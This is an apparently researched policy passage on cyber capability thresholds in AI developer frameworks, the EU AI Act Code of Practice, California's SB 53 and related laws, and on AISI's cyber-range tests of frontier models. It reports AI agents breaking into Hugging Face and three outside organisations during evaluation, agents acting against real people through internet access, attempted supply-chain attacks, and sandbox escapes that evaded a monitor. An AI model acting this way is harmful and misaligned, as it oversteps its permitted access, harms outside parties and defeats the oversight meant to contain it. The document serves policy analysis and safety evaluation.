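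OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, played no part in that incident. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met its Critical threshold. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI had found that Astra did meet the threshold, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

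The strongest evidence, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal and then supervised it only for safety and validation, and weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an exploit that escaped the browser's protective sandbox. This took 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found flaws in a hardened kernel, the core of an operating system, and turned one into a working attack within 12 hours.

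Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Irregular may reserve "fully hardened" for better-defended systems than the ones OpenAI chose. OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without the public internet. Still, Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or new end-to-end strategies against hardened targets, so someone who had only Irregular's results could reasonably have placed Astra below that threshold. OpenAI's expert tests covered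 one browser and one operating system, so its conclusion about "many" systems also involved some judgement. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

Despite the Critical classification, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. It had concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected users. The company had also slowed its research over the summer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. OpenAI attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so it is difficult to tell how much of it the threshold caused.

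### Have developers moved their thresholds?

A threshold set in advance is useful only if the developer does not change it as its models approach it. OpenAI has so far kept its definition of Critical, which was essentially the same when Astra crossed that threshold as in the April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, suggested that a model could count as High if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks. Jackson and colleagues note that OpenAI later removed this measure for unknown reasons. It was one of the few numbers in any developer's cyber threshold. The equivalent of High in OpenAI's newer legal framework also requires that the model provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". A model that helped only large criminal groups might therefore reach High but not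 the equivalent tier in the legal framework.

The tests used to apply the thresholds have changed much more than the wording. For Astra, OpenAI retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench because its models had come close to the maximum score. It also dropped the evaluation it had used two months earlier to rule out Critical for Sol, and adopted new benchmarks and expert-led experiments instead. Replacing a test that no longer distinguishes between strong models is sensible. But a developer can also raise or lower a threshold in effect by changing the test, and outsiders would find this much harder to notice than a change in the published wording.

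Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Frontier Model Forum published its comparison with Anthropic's older cyber wording. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how the original policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 replaced this with a policy that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to the news summary *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. That explanation concerns capability thresholds in general, so it is not evidence that Anthropic moved a cyber threshold because a model was approaching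 it.

Four more versions followed in under five months. The latest, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It relies heavily on published risk reports and provides for outside review of them. This gives outsiders more to check than a threshold alone would, but reviewers still need a standard for how much cyber risk is too much.

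## What cyber thresholds do AI laws contain?

The EU and three US states now legally require frontier safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. Their laws cover models based on training compute. None of them sets its own cyber capability threshold, and they largely leave developers to set one. The state laws also define a catastrophe, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

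### The EU's compute presumption

The heaviest duties on general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act apply to models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

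The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. A model that crossed the threshold in 2023 may now be far less capable than the best models, while a recent small model that is unusually good at hacking may fall below it. Officials could still designate the small model if they found out about it.

Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to open-weight models too. If the small firm with the penetration-testing agent has downloaded a model above the threshold, the model's provider should already have considered how intruders might use it. The firm probably doesn't have these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a provider's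 duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is far more than fine-tuning normally needs.

### "Cyber offence" in the Code of Practice

The Act mentions offensive cyber capabilities only in a recital, so the detail comes from the *Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not signatories and would have to show compliance another way.

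The Code lists four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. One is "cyber offence", defined as "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". This includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers and significantly increasing the potential impact of their operations, for instance by automating vulnerability discovery or exploit writing. The definition covers both uplift and automation, but "significantly" has no fixed meaning here or in the developers' own policies.

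A signatory then writes scenarios in which the risk could materialise, tests the model, and works out how the harm would come about. Next, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm, though the estimate can be as simple as "moderate" or "critical". Finally, it compares the result with its own risk tiers, allowing a safety margin for uncertainty, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

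The Code uses tiers as its thresholds. Tiers must be measurable and refer to model capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. Signatories may use different criteria for some other risks if tiers are unsuitable, but not for cyber offence. They must also forecast when their models will pass the highest tier those models have reached so far. However, the Code lets signatories set the level of each tier.

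Suppose one company's top cyber tier covers models that can take over a small, unpatched office network without human help, and another's covers only models that can shut down a national electricity grid without human help. Both sets of tiers meet the formal requirements if neither company's model has reached its top tier yet. But the second company could release a far more dangerous model before its strictest safeguards applied.

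The Code still requires the second company to justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to give the office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The testers must draw out at least as much capability as the relevant attackers could, and must test the model as it is expected to be used, including with the same tools and harness. This largely settles whether to test the model alone or the whole agent, which many developers' thresholds leave unclear.

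The Code is much more specific about the non-state attacker that signatories must consider when they protect their own models from theft. Its glossary describes this attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code does not use the same profile to define the uplift that counts as cyber offence, although it could have, for example with a test of whether a model lets one novice do the work of that team.

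### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

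The powers took effect shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, Mills (2026) dates the requests to 1 September and says they went to more than 30 companies. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

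The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's duties concern models on the EU market, whereas OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own evaluation. Even a precise capability threshold would not have settled whether the Act applies, because that has little to do with how capable the agents were.

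### Three state laws and a federal bill

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical, and the wording of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* supports this. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a federal version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July 2026.

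| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Bill |
| Models covered | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Developers with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years |
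| Weapons named in the "assistance" clause | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same | Same | The same four, and cyber |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly | Yearly |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Same as New York | $1 million per violation per day |

In these laws, the compute figure determines which models are covered, and the revenue figure determines which developers have the fuller duties. The harm figures define "catastrophic risk", which a developer's framework must address. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, describe its safeguards and follow its own framework. The statute sets no level for those thresholds, so it has the same gap as the EU Code. A developer does not break SB 53 simply by releasing a model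 that poses a catastrophic risk.

The definition is also incomplete as a risk threshold because it specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. It requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so a developer that estimated a 1% yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack would still have to decide whether 1% was material.

The small firm is outside these laws. SB 53 counts the original training towards a model's total, so a fine-tuned version of a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is also a frontier model. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. If the original developer stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, nobody who trains or fine-tunes the model has a duty under SB 53. The EU would still presume systemic risk for a model trained with between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

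### Assistance and autonomy

Under SB 53, harm on the required scale counts as a catastrophic risk only if it arises from a model doing one of three things: providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user. The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks, along with murder, assault, extortion and theft. The clause on assistance does not mention them. New York and Illinois structure their definitions the same way.

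The definition therefore doesn't cover a model that helps a person carry out a cyberattack, as long as the person meaningfully supervises the model. A court could well decide that the operators of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign exercised meaningful oversight by approving its main steps, even though the AI did most of the tactical work. An attacker could also avoid the definition by personally approving each exploit, without making the attack any less harmful.

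This leaves out most of what developers mean by uplift. The law would treat a model that taught a thousand novices to hack into hospitals quite differently from one that taught a single novice to make a nerve agent. The distinction has some justification, because information about vulnerabilities has far more legitimate uses than information about nerve agents. But the legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the catastrophic risks that could come from malicious use, which usually involves a person supervising the model.

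The FRONTIER Act would close this gap by adding a "cyber weapon" to the assistance clause. The bill doesn't define the term, which could mean a self-spreading program that wipes computers, a single working exploit, or the small firm's agent. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that is "not publicly available". This sets a rough baseline, but it is unclear whether help that anyone could get from an open-weight model counts as publicly available.

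All four texts treat public information more carefully, excluding the risks it poses only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's output by showing that an earlier foundation model gave the same information. This partly answers Jackson and colleagues' objection to using existing AI as the baseline. The FRONTIER Act keeps this exclusion but does not repeat its wording in the assistance clause, so a court would have to decide how the two provisions interact.

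The bill would also set a standard of acceptable risk for the largest developers. Licensed private bodies would assess whether a developer's safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Aviation rules, by contrast, do not allow a higher crash rate for very useful aircraft. A security agent that repaired thousands of flaws might pass the bill's test despite a substantial chance of enabling a disaster, and the bill provides no method for comparing benefits with risk.

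According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would displace state rules on frontier AI such as SB 53. A new official could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. Developers are finding ways to get more capability out of the same compute, so regulators may well need a lower threshold.

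### Three cyberattacks and the billion-dollar limit

The harm definitions are easier to judge when applied to particular attacks. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a self-spreading program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It was first distributed through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread to companies around the world. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

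NotPetya did not involve a frontier model, but a similar program might today. NotPetya's damage was about ten times SB 53's limit, and a court would probably treat it as a single incident because a single release caused it. But SB 53's definition would not apply if state hackers used a model to write the program and then released it themselves, because the model would have assisted them under supervision. The program would then spread without supervision, but it is not the frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would very probably cover this case, because NotPetya is a cyber weapon on almost any definition.

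The second case did involve AI. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. If all 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, which is less than 1% of the limit even with all the victims counted as one incident. The criminal was also directing the work, so the condition on human oversight would have been another obstacle to qualifying.

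In a third, hypothetical case, criminals use the same model over one year to carry out 3,000 ransomware attacks that cost $500,000 each. The total is $1.5 billion, but each attack causes only 0.05% of the damage that the definition requires. If the attacks are separate incidents, none of them meets the definition. The FRONTIER Act has the same limit.

The result depends partly on what "single incident" means, which none of the texts defines. If one agent ran all 3,000 attacks from the same servers under one instruction, a prosecutor could argue that the campaign was a single incident. That would be very hard to argue if unconnected criminals carried out the 3,000 attacks. The victims' losses would be the same in both cases, but the second is closer to what people fear when a model makes an ordinary crime easier to commit.

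The EU Code has no monetary threshold or single-incident rule. Its definition of cyber offence includes "attack scaling", so a provider could hardly leave the third case out of its scenarios. It is less certain that the attacks in that case were "sophisticated", since ordinary ransomware may be simple. The Code therefore covers more kinds of cyber harm than SB 53, but it is harder for a developer to tell in advance what it covers.

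### Does lost business count as property damage?

Much of the cost of a cyberattack comes from business the victim loses while its systems are down. The shipping company Maersk, for example, estimated that it lost up to $300 million to NotPetya, largely because of interrupted business. SB 53 covers "damage to, or loss of, property", including intangible property, so destroyed data and ransom payments probably qualify. The statute excludes falls in the value of equity and does not mention lost revenue.

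The Act's text can be read to include or exclude lost revenue. The legislature expressly excluded only losses in share value, so it may have meant to include other financial losses, and the Act tells courts to interpret it liberally. The narrower reading is that shares are property, so an owner whose shares fall in value has arguably suffered damage to property, and the legislature needed an express exclusion to keep those losses out. Revenue that a company has not yet earned is an expectation rather than something it owns, so no exclusion was necessary. The narrower reading seems somewhat stronger, but a court could reasonably choose either.

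Whether lost business counts makes little difference for NotPetya. Even if it accounted for 85% of the $10 billion, the remaining $1.5 billion would exceed the limit. It would matter more in the hypothetical ransomware case. Suppose each $500,000 loss consists of a $100,000 ransom, $100,000 for repairs and $300,000 in lost business. Without the lost business, the 3,000 attacks cause $600 million in property damage, which would be below the limit even if a court treated them as one incident.

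Espionage raises a similar problem. An intruder who copies a company's designs leaves the files in place but destroys their secrecy. A trade secret is intangible property, so its exposure might count as damage. That damage would be hard to value in dollars, particularly when the thief is a foreign government that never sells what it has taken.

### The case for a narrow definition

These gaps exist partly because SB 53 uses thresholds that are easy to check. A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins and look up its own revenue, so it usually knows early whether the law applies. A small company doesn't have to hire lawyers to find out whether its model offers "significant" uplift. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft likewise includes a statement that the bill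 reached only well-resourced companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

The single-incident rule also has a sensible purpose, because a total across incidents would depend on how many customers a model had as well as on how dangerous it was. Hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and a few of them will commit crimes with it. If the law added up every theft and fraud in which the model played some part, almost any successful model might eventually pass $1 billion, as email and spreadsheets presumably would.

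Another argument is that legislators don't yet know enough to write anything more specific. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. A statute that named a particular hacking benchmark in 2025 might already be useless, because OpenAI's models quickly became too capable for the tests used to rate them.

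These are good arguments for a compute filter and for disclosure, but weaker ones for the harm definition. The compute figure is clear, but "meaningful human oversight", "cyberattack" and "single incident" are not, and a developer needs all three to decide whether a cyber scenario belongs in its framework. Counting only the harm that a model adds could also address the concern about popular models, although it would require an estimate of uplift. The current definition suits a disaster such as an attack on a power grid much better than a steady increase in ordinary intrusions, yet the evidence of misuse so far consists mostly of intrusions.

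The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass further laws. Because the law's burden is narrow, a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations could pose such risks in a good harness without triggering any report to the state.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the state has not yet published its own account of incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must begin producing anonymous, aggregated yearly summaries on 1 January 2027. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported or whether any involved hacking.

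They may not learn much about hacking from the summaries either. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois. But loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in probably met neither condition. It might still have qualified if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its monitoring in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so developers would have to report a loss of control like this one.

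SB 53 makes some promises by developers enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and one that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex therefore raised a possible breach of state law as well as a broken promise. The dispute depended on what OpenAI's wording required, and SB 53 provides no separate standard for judging it.

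Making frameworks enforceable can also encourage developers to promise less. Only OpenAI's legal framework includes the condition about uplift to small organisations, so anyone who wants to know OpenAI's obligations must check which of its two frameworks applies. The condition does not prove that the company was trying to limit its liability.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas complaint, which a watchdog group raised using public documents, fits that prediction. Illinois's yearly audits should provide better evidence from 2028, but the auditors will check whether developers comply with the law's requirements, not whether they have set their cyber thresholds too high.

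Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) assess SB 53 more favourably in *Trust but Verify*, describing it as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a "critical first step" but says that California needs stronger arrangements for testing models and must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Developers have published a great deal about their models' hacking abilities since the law took effect, but OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing such results before then, so it is hard to say how much of this the law has caused.

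California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", including its single-incident rule and treatment of cyberattacks.

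## Can cyber capability be measured well enough for a legal threshold?

A legal capability threshold needs tests that can show both that a model is above the threshold and that a model is below it. Current tests can show quite convincingly that a model can carry out an attack. They are much weaker evidence that a model cannot, because a failure may only mean that the tester allowed too little time or supplied poor tools.

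### What each kind of test can show

Testers mainly use five methods.

| Method | What happens | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | The model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string | It has a particular skill | Whether it can link many skills together |
| Real software | The model looks for unknown flaws in a product and tries to exploit them | It can do the real thing at least once | Whether a failure means a weak model or sound software |
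| Cyber range | The model attacks a whole simulated network | It can plan and carry out a long operation | Whether it would succeed against live defenders |
| Task length | Testers compare the tasks a model completes with the time a skilled person needs for them | Roughly how much work it can do alone | How it handles longer or different tasks |
| Uplift study | People attempt the same tasks with and without the model | How much it helps people of that skill | How much it would help anyone else |

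Tests on real software are the most convincing when the model succeeds, but they are hard to repeat. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes several zero-days that Astra found and GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular is reporting them to the people responsible for the products, and once those people fix the flaws, the next model will be tested on different software.

Uplift studies come closest to measuring what many developers' thresholds describe, but they need many participants. In the hypothetical test of 40 novices against Microsoft's threshold, two of 20 succeeded without the model and six of 20 with it. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. A larger study would give a clearer answer, but recruiting and supervising several hundred volunteers takes time, and developers may have released a better model by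 then.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed results on models attacking networks without human help. Its cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a small corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

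Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of that network, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

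AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished both ranges. By December 2026, AISI had moved on to Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI had deliberately left a route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy.

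| Model | Range | Successful attempts | Budget or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens each |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens each |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens each |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens each |
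| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | Median of $429 and 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | Median of $168 and 15.4 hours |

The Zero Energy results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median costs and times come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

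The two Astra models were given only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built some of their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it believes the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of these models.

These results are more relevant to autonomy thresholds than to uplift thresholds. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, Zorz notes, so the success rates don't show how far a novice would get with the models' help.

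### How fast is capability growing?

AISI also tracks growth by task length, using a separate set of shorter tasks. It measures length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

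Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, also tested ten security professionals and estimated that capability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. Lyptus used a 50% success rate and a slightly smaller token budget, so its task lengths aren't directly comparable with AISI's, but it is reassuring that both found a doubling time of around half a year.

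The exact figure is less certain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single model's result. But the tasks could all be unrepresentative in the same way, for example if models do better on self-contained exercises than on real work of the same length.

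For a legislator, the trend matters more than the exact figure. If a bill takes 18 months to pass and come into force, task length would grow about fivefold at the slower rate and 14-fold at the faster one.

### Cheaper and open-weight models

A threshold that only the most expensive models could reach would affect very few companies, but cheaper models are close behind. In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, performed about as well as closed models (those available only through the developer's service) released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

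The smaller figure comes from short tasks, where GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. When a run stalls, it is also unclear whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

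The models differed more in price than in skill. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly weaker on the range, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

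The newest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and the model roughly matches Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than the old ones. Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed broadly the same while the capability available to everyone has risen. The small firm could now build its penetration-testing agent on an open model about as capable as one of last summer's leading closed models.

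### When a test becomes too easy

Once models score close to the maximum, a test no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on AISI's six longest tasks.

To measure task length, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its cyber ranges. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. The limit is reasonable for comparing models over time, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker can use more tokens.

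Harder tests may not stay difficult for long. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. A statute that named Zero Energy as its test for distinguishing between the best models would have needed amending almost immediately. The test could still identify models that had passed that level.

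### Tools, attempts and spending

Testers have to decide how much effort to put into finding out what a model can do. Until late 2025, a larger budget rarely changed the result of a cyber test, because most models soon got stuck. AISI and Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger. AISI expects that Mythos Preview would have done better on The Last Ones with more than 100 million tokens, and says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

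The harness can matter as much as the model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk, and that assessments should cover the model together with its harness, tools and degree of autonomy. This is a problem for a rule about models, because a small firm's harness could push a model over the threshold after its developer had found in good faith that it was below.

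Even the same tester can get different scores for the same model. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert-level puzzles in AISI's first report. The Korean outlet Digital Today reports that it scored 68.6% on the hardest set of tasks in a later AISI report. The tasks or the number of attempts may have changed, or the difference may be chance. A law with a 70% threshold would have covered Mythos Preview after the first report but not after the later one.

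Testers must also choose whether to assess a model with its safeguards on or off. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards, so its results don't describe the service available to the public. OpenAI reports that with the safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to trick it. Testing without safeguards suits a capability threshold, because safeguards can fail and thieves might steal the model. It is the only sensible test for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals.

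Test results also depend on whether the model has internet access. AISI used to allow it in some cyber tests because real attackers have it. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one test had used that access to act against real people, and it paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter controls AISI has introduced since then. The controls were necessary, but a model that cannot look anything up during a test may do worse than it would when used by an attacker.

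### Networks with nobody watching

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, two cyber ranges, have no defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms. From the results on these ranges, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

Zero Energy was closer to a real target because it had automated protection on its machines and followed many standard security practices. But it had no security team to notice an intruder and respond. AISI had also turned off one important Windows protection, which did not work well in the simulation, and the software had no updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The next version will test breaking in from outside separately from moving around inside.

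The range also differs from a real company in ways that could make it either harder or easier to attack. It is small and has no cloud services or real users, so an intruder has fewer ways in but also less to search through. According to Thesis9, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do on this range, but they might do worse against a company with staff watching the alarms.

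Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the setting, when the network was actively defended. The company's automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. Alias Robotics builds such systems, so it has an interest in the result. The wide range suggests that "actively defended" would be nearly as vague in a statute as "hardened".

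AISI has tested models against a monitor in a different setting, a simulated sandbox that restricts what the model can reach. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that in the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. But AISI excluded the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate to about 16%. If a legal threshold didn't specify how to count refusals, the same model could therefore fall above or below it.

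### Models that suspect a test

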